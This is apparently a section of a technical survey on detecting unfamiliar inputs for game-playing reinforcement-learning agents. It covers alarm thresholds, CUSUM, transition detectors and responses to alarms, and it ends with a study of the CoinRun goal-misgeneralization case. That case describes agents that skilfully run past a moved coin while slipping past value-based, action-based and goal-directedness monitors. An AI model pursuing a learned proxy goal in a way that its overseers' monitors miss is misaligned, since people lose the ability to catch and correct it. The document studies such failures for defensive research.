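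λ and the corrupted share c have to be tuned together. The average detection loss gives corrupted frames a total weight of λc and clean ones λ(1 − c). With λ at 0.5 and c at 25%, these weights are 0.125 and 0.375. Changing the settings to 0.25 and 50% leaves the weight on corrupted frames at 0.125 but cuts the weight on clean frames to the same value. The head may then raise more false alarms at a fixed threshold, even though the total pull from corrupted frames has not changed.

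The effect of λ also depends on the size of a game's rewards. If all of a DQN's rewards double, its errors double too, and its squared loss becomes four times as large. The detection loss then has about a quarter of its former influence at the same λ. Settings are easier to compare across games when papers report the ratio of the detection gradient's length to the playing gradient's length in the shared layers.

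A full grid of five values of λ and four corrupted shares, plus one agent without detection training, has 21 settings, or 210 training runs with ten agents per setting. A smaller plan is to fix the share at 25%, test all five values of λ and the agent without detection training, and then try the other three shares with the two best values. That takes 12 settings and 120 runs. The comparison should also include the detached head, which can use the agents that learned without a detection loss.

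As with any other setting, researchers should choose λ and the corrupted share on tuning shifts and report the final figures on held-out ones.

### Choosing between agents

AUROC summarizes detection across all thresholds, but an operator will use only one. For choosing between agents, it is more useful to plot each agent's return on clean episodes against the share of unfamiliar episodes it detects at a fixed false-alarm rate. Each agent needs its own threshold, set on clean episodes, because two heads may have quite different scores at the same false-alarm rate.

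An agent is dominated if another agent scores at least as high on both return and detection rate, and higher on at least one of them. The numbers below are invented, and all five agents raise a false alarm in the same share of familiar episodes.

| Agent | Return on familiar episodes | Unfamiliar episodes detected | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70% | No |
| B | 94 | 95% | No |
| C | 97 | 80% | No |
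| D | 96 | 75% | Yes, by C |
| E | 93 | 90% | Yes, by B |

We can discard agents D and E however serious a missed detection is. The remaining agents form the return–detection frontier, where an agent that does better on one measure does worse on the other.

Before discarding an agent, researchers should check that the differences between agents are larger than the uncertainty. If B detects 19 of 20 unfamiliar episodes and A detects 14, their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 75% to 100% for B and 46% to 88% for A. With 200 episodes at the same detection rates, the intervals would narrow to about 91% to 98% and 63% to 76% and would no longer overlap. These intervals account for the choice of episodes but not for differences between training runs.

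To choose between A and B, suppose a fraction p of episodes is unfamiliar and each missed one costs 500 points. This figure is invented too. For simplicity, the agents earn nothing in unfamiliar episodes, and a correct alarm avoids the whole cost of a miss. The average value per episode is then

- A: 100(1 − p) − 0.30 × 500p
- B: 94(1 − p) − 0.05 × 500p

If p is the fraction of episodes that are unfamiliar, B's value minus A's is 131p − 6, so B is worth more than A when p is above 6/131, or about 4.6%. If 1% of episodes are unfamiliar, A is worth 97.5 and B about 92.8. At 10%, A is worth 75 and B about 82.1.

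C is never the best choice under this rule, even though no agent dominates it. At a miss penalty of 500, C is better than A only when p is above about 5.7%, and better than B only when p is below about 3.8%. Changing the miss penalty moves both limits, but there is still no value of p at which C beats both.

By the same calculation, if each miss loses 100 points, B is better only when more than about 19% of episodes are unfamiliar. If each miss loses 5,000 points, that threshold falls to about 0.5%. The threshold also depends on the detection rates, which may not hold outside the test. If B detected only 80% of unfamiliar episodes in operation while A still detected 70%, and each miss lost 500 points, B would be better only when more than about 10.7% of episodes were unfamiliar.

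## Turning frame scores into alarms and responses

An OOD score is useful during play only once someone has chosen an alarm threshold and decided how the agent should respond to an alarm. The threshold normally has to be set from clean episodes, because nobody has examples of the unfamiliar frames the agent will encounter.

### Setting the threshold on clean episodes

The simplest way to set a threshold is to take a percentile of the scores on familiar frames. To flag 1% of familiar frames, a researcher with scores for 10,000 clean ones sets the threshold at the score that only 100 of them exceed. This assumes that familiar frames in later play will have the same distribution of scores, and that the 10,000 frames represent it well. They may not if they come from only a few episodes, since ten Breakout episodes include at most ten separate examples of a nearly cleared wall, however many frames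 each one lasts.

Setting the threshold at the highest clean score, rather than at a percentile, is unreliable. Haider and colleagues compared the highest and average clean scores as thresholds for PEDM, their detector based on prediction errors. The highest score gave an F1 of 0.92 on CartPole but only 0.60 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the average gave 0.83. Every task had five clean episodes for setting the threshold, but HalfCheetah's lasted 1,000 steps and the others 150 to 200. The researchers explain that the extra steps produced more peaks in the clean scores, which pushed the maximum too high. A percentile avoids this problem because it does not keep rising as the clean data grow.

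Conformal calibration corrects the percentile for the limited number of clean examples. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the *n* clean scores are sorted from lowest to highest. With 20 scores and a target of 5%, this is the 20th, or highest. A new clean score is equally likely to fall into any of the 21 gaps around the 20 old ones, so it exceeds the highest with a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. The ordinary 95th percentile would be the 19th score, which a new one exceeds with a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected percentile and so treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

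As with the conformal version of MDX, the old and new scores must be exchangeable, meaning equally likely to occur in any order. The false-alarm rate is an average over all the clean samples the researcher might have collected. With 99 clean scores and a target of 1%, the threshold from a particular sample still has about a 14% chance of a true false-alarm rate above 2%.

### False alarms in long episodes

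A threshold that rarely raises a false alarm on any one frame can still raise too many over a whole game. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, an episode of 1,000 frames has an average of 10 false alarms, all within just over a minute if the agent makes fifteen decisions a second.

Correlation between frames does not change this average, because the expected number of alarms is the sum of the 1,000 individual probabilities. But neighbouring stacks are so alike that one false alarm is usually followed by several more, which affects how the alarms are distributed across episodes. The table shows three patterns with the same average.

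| Pattern of false alarms | Average flagged frames per episode | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame independent | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| Bursts of 50 frames at random times | 10 | About 18% |
| All frames in an episode, or none | 10 | 1% |

If any alarm ends the game, the last column matters more than the average. If frames are independent, keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a false alarm rate of about 0.005% per frame, or one frame in 19,500. Estimating a rate that low requires a lot of clean play.

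#### Calibrating on whole episodes

A better approach is to take the highest score from each clean episode and calibrate on those maxima. With 99 clean episodes and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest maximum. If the episodes are exchangeable, the chance that a new familiar episode raises any alarm is then at most 5%, however strongly its frames are correlated. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates on whole trajectories because each transition depends on the history before it.

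However, clean episodes are much scarcer than clean frames. A 5% target needs at least 19 episodes, and a 1% target needs at least 99. These episodes must also be about as long as those in operation, because a longer episode has more chances to produce a high frame score.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this kind of constant threshold simple but conservative. In the earlier Breakout example, scores drift from 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose individual episodes stray from this path by at most 0.1. A constant threshold would have to be about 0.5 to avoid false alarms late in the game, so it would miss static that scores 0.3 at the start. A threshold that stays 0.1 above the usual path would start at 0.2 and detect the static.

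*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a time-varying threshold of this kind to limit false alarms on successful robot runs. The *Robot-WATCHDOG* version sets the threshold at each step to the average clean score plus a margin, which is based on how far whole clean episodes stray from that average. In a game, indexing the threshold by progress, such as the number of bricks left, may work better than indexing it by time, because two players can reach the same position at very different times.

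A valid calibration only limits false alarms. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in an episode, but notes that this does not guarantee the detector will catch failures. Such a guarantee would require examples of failures or assumptions about what the unfamiliar situations look like. The bound can also stop holding if clean data shift after calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that wear, changing conditions and sensor drift can cause such a shift in a robot's data. Further training or a new difficulty setting could do the same for a game agent, so the operator should recalibrate after either one.

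### Adding up evidence over time

A faint but persistent corruption may raise every score a little without pushing any of them over the threshold. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and faint static raises the mean to 0.3. A threshold of 0.433 gives a 1% false-alarm rate per frame, but each frame with static has only a 9% chance of exceeding it.

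If the scores are independent, averaging the last 16 reduces the standard deviation to 0.025. The 1% threshold falls to 0.258, and once all 16 frames contain static, the average exceeds it 95% of the time. The window takes about a second to fill. Averaging also helps less when scores are correlated. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.9 that fades with distance, averaging 16 of them cuts the standard deviation by 22% instead of 75%. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* uses a 50-step average that gives the most weight to recent scores, which should shorten the delay. It calibrates on the highest smoothed value in each clean episode.

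#### The CUSUM rule

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and has no fixed window. It adds up how far each score exceeds a reference value and never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − k).

Here A_t is the OOD score at step t, and k is a reference value somewhat above the average clean score. The total starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit h. In this run, k is 0.25, h is 0.4, and static begins at frame 5.

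| Frame | Score A_t | A_t − k | Total S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45, alarm |

No score in this run reaches 0.433, so a detector that tested each frame separately would have missed the static. The reset to zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a negative total that the static would first have to cancel. Without the reset, the total at frame 8 would be only 0.32.

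Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays correct ones. The figures below come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores, using the same clean mean, standard deviation and static as before. They are in frames, including the frame that triggers the alarm.

| Rule | Average frames to detect the static | Average frames between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single score above 0.433 | 11 | 100 (7 seconds) |
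| CUSUM, h = 0.4 | 8 | 340 (23 seconds) |
| CUSUM, h = 0.6 | 12 | 2,600 (3 minutes) |
| CUSUM, h = 0.8 | 16 | 19,000 (21 minutes) |
| CUSUM, h = 1.0 | 20 | 141,000 (2.6 hours) |

At h = 0.4, CUSUM detects changes faster than the single-frame rule and raises fewer false alarms. Each further increase of 0.2 in h adds about four frames of delay, roughly a quarter of a second, and makes false alarms more than seven times rarer. Scores from real games are correlated, so false alarms would probably be more frequent than this. Choosing h from the highest CUSUM total in each clean episode is therefore safer than using a formula.

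If k equals the average clean score, the total doesn't tend to return to zero, and its typical size grows with the square root of time. A game four times as long therefore needs a limit about twice as high. A common remedy is to set k halfway between the average clean score and the average score under the smallest shift worth detecting.

A CUSUM alarm can also be slow to clear. After 200 frames of static in the example, the total would be about 10 and would take another 200 clean frames to return to zero. If the alarm controls the agent, the program should cap the total slightly above h.

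### Detectors that use transitions and sequences

Accumulating scores over frames cannot help if the single-frame score misses the change, as it may when only the physics has changed. Researchers have developed most transition and sequence detectors on control tasks, where each observation is a short list of positions and speeds.

#### Forecasting the next observations

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built a benchmark from seven control tasks, including CartPole, LunarLander and four simulated walking or running robots. Partway through an episode, they either corrupted up to 20% of the agent's readings or changed the dynamics, for example by adding wind or altering gravity. They avoided changes that made the agent fail almost immediately, because a robot on its back is easy to recognize as abnormal.

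The main detector, RIQN, has a memory and predicts a distribution of future observations. Its score is the average distance between samples from this distribution and the actual observations. Averaged over RIQN and three simpler forecasting methods, AUROC ranged across tasks from 0.92 to 0.96 for corrupted readings, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. Forecasting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped with slowly drifting sensors but generally not with abrupt changes.

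Danesh and Fern used CUSUM to raise alarms, with average delays of about 5 to 7 steps, but the detectors also flagged 9% to 18% of clean steps. A detector that flagged 18% of CartPole steps at random would raise its first alarm after five or six steps on average, while the forecasting methods took 6.5 to 6.8. Danesh and Fern say that practical use would require false-alarm rates orders of magnitude lower.

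PEDM predicts only one step ahead. Each of its five networks predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and the detector draws 200 samples from each prediction. Haider and colleagues found that the smallest error among the samples worked best as the score, because one correct prediction is enough to count a transition as familiar. In a game, this could prevent false alarms when a monster turns at random.

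PEDM's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 on four control tasks with severe changes, such as an outside force on the robot. With changes of about 1%, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance, but the agents' rewards also hardly changed. Using the spread of the predictions instead of their error reduced AUROC on the severe changes to between 0.48 and 0.74. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes about unfamiliar states. They also could not reproduce RIQN's published results, and in their tests of severe changes its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.67.

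#### DEXTER and noise that is correlated over time

Nasvytis and colleagues tested DEXTER, their time-series detector, on a harder problem than detecting added noise. They trained agents in environments with noise that was independent from one step to the next. Partway through a test episode, they made the noise depend on its value either one or two steps earlier, so the detector had to notice a change in the noise's pattern.

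| Task, with noise in the observations | DEXTER, AUROC | PEDM, AUROC | DEXTER with CUSUM, steps to alarm | PEDM with CUSUM, steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.81–0.93 | 0.51–0.62 | 13–23 | 79–199 |
| Acrobot | 0.71–0.99 | 0.50–0.57 | 8–43 | 80–199 |
| Reacher, one-step correlation | 0.67–0.97 | 0.81–0.87 | 12–61 | 18–21 |
| Reacher, two-step correlation | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.51 | 72–197 | 194–201 |

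The ranges cover light, medium and strong noise. Values near 200 mean the detector usually raised no alarm before the episode ended. DEXTER was clearly better on CartPole and Acrobot, which involve balancing or swinging a pole. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, both detectors performed poorly when the noise depended on its own value two steps earlier.

Two details make the results harder to interpret. Nasvytis and colleagues say the size of the noise stayed constant, but their formula adds fresh noise to a multiple of the old value. With their example multiple of 0.95, the standard deviation would grow to 3.2 times its original size unless the program scaled down the fresh noise. Their printed procedure also sets the alarm limit without the CUSUM reset but uses the reset during testing. The reset can raise the totals but never lower them, so more than the target 1% of clean episodes could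 trigger a false alarm.

The ranking reversed when Nasvytis and colleagues tested the detectors on the severe changes that Haider's group designed. With severe noise in CartPole's actions, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 and raised an alarm after 1.7 steps on average, while DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.55 and took 69 steps. This suggests using both kinds of detector, as Nasvytis and colleagues propose. But DEXTER was also worse on severe changes than on minor ones in all five CartPole tests, and its need for a ten-step window doesn't fully explain why.

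#### DEEDEE's two statistics

DEXTER extracts 794 statistics from each part of the observation. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with two. One is the average over the last ten steps. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones in the window. It equals s · exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of squared differences between the latest value and the others, and s and σ are constants. Like DEXTER, *DEEDEE* uses isolation forests to turn the statistics into an OOD score.

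On CartPole and Reacher with time-correlated noise, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 tests and tied in one. Its scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.96. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM. PEDM was far better at detecting most of the severe changes to Reacher, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on four of the five, while DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72.

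Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two statistics that ignore the order of earlier steps can detect correlation over time. A likely reason is that independent noise mostly cancels out in a ten-step average, while correlated noise does not. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.32 when the noise is independent and 0.92 when its correlation is 0.95. An average far from its usual value is therefore a sign of correlation, which the detector never measures directly.

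#### A conditional autoencoder and its guarantee

Prashant and colleagues tested their detector, which uses five conditional variational autoencoders, on LunarLander, Pendulum, CartPole and Ant, a four-legged robot. On LunarLander, its average AUROC for altered dynamics was 0.762, compared with 0.657 for DEXTER and 0.648 for PEDM. On the other three tasks, its average ranged from 0.733 to 0.814. DEXTER did better than the new detector on Ant, Pendulum and CartPole when the change was a random disturbance to the agent's actions.

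The paper claims that conformal calibration guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, but the calibration uses only clean transitions. The detector sets its threshold at the δ quantile of the clean reconstruction errors, so with δ at 0.05, 95% of clean errors are above it. The alarm sounds only when all five errors are above the threshold. This would happen for 77% of clean transitions if the errors were independent, and for more if they were positively correlated.

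A detector that flags most transitions will also catch many unfamiliar ones, as long as their errors tend to be at least as large as those of clean transitions. Calibration on clean data cannot show whether this holds. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false-alarm rate. This does not affect their AUROC comparisons with other detectors.

#### From state readings to game frames

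None of these five studies tested its detector on game pixels. The closest test is still by Mittag and colleagues, who used a compressed version of miniature Breakout.

DEXTER and DEEDEE would be awkward to apply directly to frames because both fit one isolation forest per input value and average their scores. An 84 × 84 frame would need 7,056 forests. If a 12 × 12 patch raised the scores of its own pixels by 0.5, the frame's average would rise by only 0.01. The agent's 512 features would be a more manageable input.

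### Responding to an alarm

Haider and colleagues note that detection alone doesn't determine how the agent should react. The agent can stop, hand control to another policy or person, repair the frame, or discard it and act on a prediction. The number of tolerable false alarms depends on the response. Stopping the game by mistake loses all the points the agent could still have earned, while repairing a clean frame may lose almost none.

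#### Repairing the frame

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that repairs observations only after a detector raises an alarm. The detector learns to rebuild normal sequences of observations and raises an alarm if any reading differs too much from its rebuilt value. A second network, the denoiser, learns to turn corrupted observations back into clean ones. It trains on altered copies of recorded observations, so the agent never has to act on corrupted data during training and its network doesn't change.

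They tested this on five simulated robots, using PPO and TD3 agents and small disturbances computed to mislead the agents. Some of the PPO results are below.

| Robot | Kind of attack | Return without repair | Return with repair | Return with repair, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Pushes the agent away from its preferred action | 271 | 2,615 | 3,201 |
| HalfCheetah | Same | 1,072 | 6,115 | 7,634 |
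| Ant | Leads the agent to low-value actions | −157 | 1,042 | 5,538 |
| Walker2d | Learned by a second agent | −38 | 1,393 | 3,980 |

Repair helped in every test but recovered much less of the return for Ant and Walker2d. The denoiser was trained on two kinds of attack and also helped against two others, which suggests it may help with unforeseen corruption. However, each observation contained only 11 to 376 numbers, so these results may not carry over to restoring game screens.

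Without an attack, the defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their original return. The detectors were at least 95% accurate on clean observations, so some may have wrongly flagged up to 50 steps in every 1,000. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one ended the episode, but here each one only replaced a normal observation with a repaired copy.

#### Discarding the frame

If static hides the ball completely, a denoiser cannot reliably recover its position. An agent with a world model can instead ignore the frame and act on the state the model predicted. Zollicoffer and colleagues do this with camera images in the driving simulator CARLA and the robot tasks of Safety Gymnasium. Their method rejects an image if the world model's reconstruction error is high. It computes this error without the agent's history, which should keep a persistent patch from getting a low error merely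 because it also appeared in earlier frames.

For agents with several sensors, one method uses only the combination of sensors whose readings have the lowest surprise under the world model. The agent trains with sensors missing at random so that their absence doesn't itself disrupt the model. In Safety Gymnasium, this was consistently the most robust of the methods compared. In CARLA, the agent continued to earn high rewards as up to five sensors failed. Under Gaussian noise, it also performed about as well as an agent trained on that noise. However, at least one sensor always worked in these tests, whereas a typical game agent has only one screen.

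They report that both methods preserve performance better than the baselines and that the approach works with two quite different world models. None of these tests used a video game.

An agent can play from predictions only briefly, because small errors accumulate. Suppose each prediction has a 98% chance of keeping the ball's position accurate enough to play. The chance that the position is still accurate enough is 74% after one second, or 15 predictions, and 30% after four seconds. A game with monsters that turn at random would be even harder to predict. A DQN or PPO agent without a world model could reuse its last clean frame, but this would probably fail even sooner.

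#### A bad sensor or a changed game

Repairing and discarding frames both assume that the game still follows its old rules and only the picture is wrong. If that assumption fails, they can make matters worse. For example, if a new solid brick appears in the middle of the Breakout screen, a denoiser may erase it, and the agent will then see the ball bounce off empty space. If the ball starts moving at twice its usual speed, an agent that discards the surprising frames will act on predictions in which the ball is still slow.

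| Response | Bad sensor | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or hand over to a person | Safe, but often unnecessary | Usually the best choice |
| Fall back to another policy | Useful if that policy can cope with the corruption | Useful if that policy does not rely on the old rules |
| Repair the frame | Best when the corruption leaves enough information | Harmful if it removes a real change |
| Discard the frame | Best for heavy but brief corruption | Harmful, because the prediction follows the old rules |

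Stopping the agent has to mean pausing the game, because an agent that only stops moving the paddle will lose the ball. The fallback policy could be a second agent trained on heavily corrupted frames, or a simple rule that keeps the paddle under the ball. But if both policies fail on the same frames, switching between them doesn't help. In some fallback schemes, the agent gets its next move from a mentor instead.

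A single frame often doesn't show which kind of problem the agent has, so it makes sense to start with a response that is easy to reverse. For example, the program could repair or discard frames for up to a second, then pause the game if the alarm continues. It could also pause immediately if objects in clear parts of the screen keep moving differently from the world model's predictions, since that suggests new game rules more than a corrupted image. Nobody appears to have tested such a scheme on a video game, and the one-second limit would have to depend on how quickly a mistake does serious harm in the game.

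## Detecting a changed goal: the moved coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, researchers can make a trained agent fail by moving one familiar object, the coin it has to reach. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level. In the test it is somewhere else, and the agent runs past it to the end wall. The detectors researchers have tried give little useful warning of this failure.

### The original experiment

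In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which ended the episode. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the wall. Getting the coin and going right had always led to the same reward in training, so the agents had no evidence for one goal over the other, and going right seems to be easier to learn.

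The researchers then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving the coin in 2% of levels (2,000 out of 100,000) greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced the failure further. An agent that runs right can also hit the coin by accident, so the researchers estimated how often it would touch an invisible coin. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it less often than this estimate implied, so they may not have ignored it completely.

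The same paper describes three related failures. In Maze, a mouse searches for cheese or another object. In Keys and Chests, the agent needs keys to open chests but earns points only for the chests.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin in a random place | Ran past it to the wall |
| Maze, first version | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
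| Maze, second version | Yellow line as the goal | Yellow gem and red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The second version of Maze should be the easiest for a detector, because yellow gems and red lines never appeared in training. The other three tests contain only familiar objects. In the first version of Maze, Langosco and colleagues also varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

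### Why the moved coin is hard to detect

Only the level generator has changed, so the moved coin is neither a sensory nor a semantic anomaly in the usual sense. A detector has to accept new arrangements of platforms and enemies but flag a new position for the coin.

Moving the coin changes very few pixels. Procgen frames are 64 × 64 pixels, so a coin that covers 5 × 5 pixels takes up about 0.6% of the frame. The move introduces no new colours or textures, and a detector that averages evidence over the whole frame would hardly respond.

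The view also scrolls with the agent, so most frames in a test level show no coin, just as in training. A detector could flag two kinds of frame. One shows the coin with open ground beyond it, and the other shows the end wall without a coin. The second kind appears only after the agent has run past the coin.

The agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the problem either. In a presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues compare moving the coin with changing the screen contrast, which makes the agent play badly. When the coin is moved, the agent plays as skilfully as before, so its action probabilities can stay as lopsided as they were in training.

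The agent's value estimates are no better as a warning. Langosco and colleagues compared them on 950 images with and without a visible coin and found no discernible difference. The values were much higher near the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. So the part of the network that chooses moves and the part that predicts returns had learned different substitutes for the coin.

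A monitor that looks for aimless behaviour would miss the failure too. The researchers built paths by hand in a simple grid to imitate each kind of failure, and computed the probability that each path came from something pursuing a goal. A path to the goal's old position scored 0.9999, the same as a path to the correct goal, while a path that mostly wandered at random scored 0.07.

### Asking an expert for help

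Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether detection could help the CoinRun agent. They trained one PPO agent with the coin at the right end and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. When the first agent's OOD score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the move for that step. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the expert chose the move.

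#### Scores from the action probabilities

Five of the scores came from the agent's output for each move:

- the highest action probability
- the highest logit, which is a raw score before the softmax
- the probability of the move the agent actually chose
- the logit of that move
- the entropy of the action probabilities

The thresholds were percentiles of each score on ordinary training levels. With any of the five scores, the agent did better than it did without help, and no score was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help when it reached the wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level, so it usually asked after making the mistake.

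Another reason for doubt is that, with the threshold set at the *p*th percentile, the agent asked the expert for help on very close to *p*% of steps in the test levels. A threshold that flags 20% of training frames, for example, also flagged about 20% of test frames. If the two shares match at every threshold, the AUROC for separating test frames from training frames is about 0.5, which is chance. This inference is rough, because the expert's moves affect which frames the agent sees and most test frames show nothing unusual, but it suggests that the benefit came mainly from having an expert make some of the moves.

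#### SVDD

Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), a 2018 method that learns only from familiar examples. It trains a network φ to map these examples close to a fixed point c by minimizing the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖², usually with a penalty on large weights. The OOD score is the same squared distance. If c is (1, 1), a familiar frame mapped to (1.1, 0.9) scores 0.02, and a frame mapped to (2, 0) scores 2.

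The network could reduce its loss to zero by mapping every input to c, so designers usually restrict it, for instance by removing constant terms from its layers. Even then, the training objective doesn't require the network to encode the coin's position. If it maps frames to nearly the same point wherever the coin is, the score will stay low when the coin is moved.

The researchers applied SVDD to the raw frames and to features from the agent's second-to-last layer. It clearly outperformed the action-based scores when it used the agent's features, but only barely when it used raw frames. The researchers suggest the coin may be too small to stand out in a raw image.

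Neither version did better than asking for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step did about as well as SVDD and significantly better than the five action-based scores. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because they are spread over the whole level, so the expert can help before the agent passes the coin. SVDD on the agent's features also spread out its requests, but the researchers found no link between those requests and the appearance of the coin.

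#### Whether the agent represents the coin

The researchers trained two further policies to decide when to ask, using rewards from the test levels, to find out how much better an agent could do. Such training would be impossible if the shift were unknown, so these policies serve only as an upper reference. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

| Input to the asking policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
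|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given raw frames learned to request help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy given the agent's features tended to request help near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, no detector that relies only on those features could identify that the coin has moved.

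The evidence that the agent's features don't represent the coin is indirect, because a policy may ignore information that it doesn't need for a good score. Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin comparison also hints that the coin had some influence on their agents. A more direct test would be to freeze the agent and train a small classifier to predict from its features whether a coin is visible. A study listed by MATS, an AI safety research programme, found eleven channels in a maze-solving network that followed the goal's location. If the coin is absent from this agent's features, that may therefore be a product of its training and not a general property of PPO.

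### Handing over for the rest of the episode

Plaut summarizes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. In the follow-up, when the agent asks for help, the expert, or mentor, takes control for the rest of the episode. The researchers again plotted average return against how often the agent asks.

The baseline is an agent that decides at random at the start of each level whether to hand control to the mentor. If it does so with probability p, its average return is (1 − p)G_a + pG_m, where G_a is the agent's average return alone and G_m is the mentor's. Plotted against p, this is a straight line from G_a to G_m, and a detector is useful only if its results are above that line.

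As an invented example, suppose the agent gets the 10-point coin in 80% of levels and the mentor gets it in 96% of any set of levels. Handing a random 20% of levels to the mentor gives an average return of 8.32. Handing over exactly the levels that the agent would fail gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9.6 = 9.92. The mentor alone would average 9.6, which suggests that the two together can outperform the mentor because they may fail on different levels.

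Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks for help when its highest action probability is below a threshold. In the other, called Heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability q at every step. Ensembles and SVDD did not beat the random baseline. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler shift than OOD detection researchers usually study. He says all the methods had at most moderate success.

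Heuristic is essentially the random baseline from the 2024 study, except that the request to the mentor is now permanent. It doesn't use the screen image, but it can beat a random decision at the start because an unsuccessful episode usually lasts longer. The chance that the agent has asked by step t is 1 − (1 − q)^t. With q at 0.002, it is 18% for a level that the agent completes in 100 steps, but 86% if the agent is stuck at the wall until the 1,000-step limit.

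The handover may also explain why the highest action probability did so much better than in 2024. If the agent first asks for help at the wall and the expert makes only one move, the agent can turn back towards the wall on the next step, whereas a mentor who keeps control can go back for the coin. Other differences between the studies may also have contributed, and nobody appears to have separated these effects.

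Plaut warns that Heuristic works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent after 100 steps, an agent using the same rule would have asked for help in time in only 18% of those episodes. He suggests testing a version where reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. The highest action probability might also do worse there, because in the 2024 study it mostly triggered requests for help at the wall.

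The project also includes Maze, where the cheese moves away from its usual corner. Plaut lists the paper as under submission, and no Maze figures appear to be public. Maze would be a useful test of whether the ranking holds, since a mouse that reaches an empty corner can also wait safely for help.

#### Choosing a method before the test

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies the wider problem of when an agent should hand over control and when it should take it back. It compares 23 methods in 19 environments, including Procgen games. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell substantially short of the best possible results.

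Their measure subtracts a penalty for each step the expert controls. The penalty is α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 points per step. It adds up to 5 points if the expert plays the whole level, so a late request for help that still saves the episode can lose fewer points than an early one.

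They also propose a way to choose among methods without access to the expert or the test levels. The designer trains a weaker agent on fewer levels, lets the original agent act as its expert on the training levels, and picks the method that works best for this pair to use with the real expert. This seems poorly suited to the moved coin. The weaker agent fails because it lacks skill, so the designer could end up picking a method that detects clumsy play. That method could miss the CoinRun agent's failure, because the agent pursues the wrong goal skilfully.

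### Whether corruption training would help

Training a detection head on noise patches is unlikely to teach it to detect a moved coin, because both the coin and the background are familiar. Patches copied from the same game are more similar to a moved coin, but a patch copied from a random position will rarely contain a whole coin and place it on a platform where it could plausibly be.

A more promising corruption would move whole objects. CoinRun's level generator could draw the same scene twice, once with the coin by the wall and once with it on a platform, and label the second frame "unfamiliar". Redrawing the scene avoids the edges that cutting and pasting can produce. The program would have to check that the coin is visible, because otherwise the two frames may be identical. It should also include frames of the wall without its coin.

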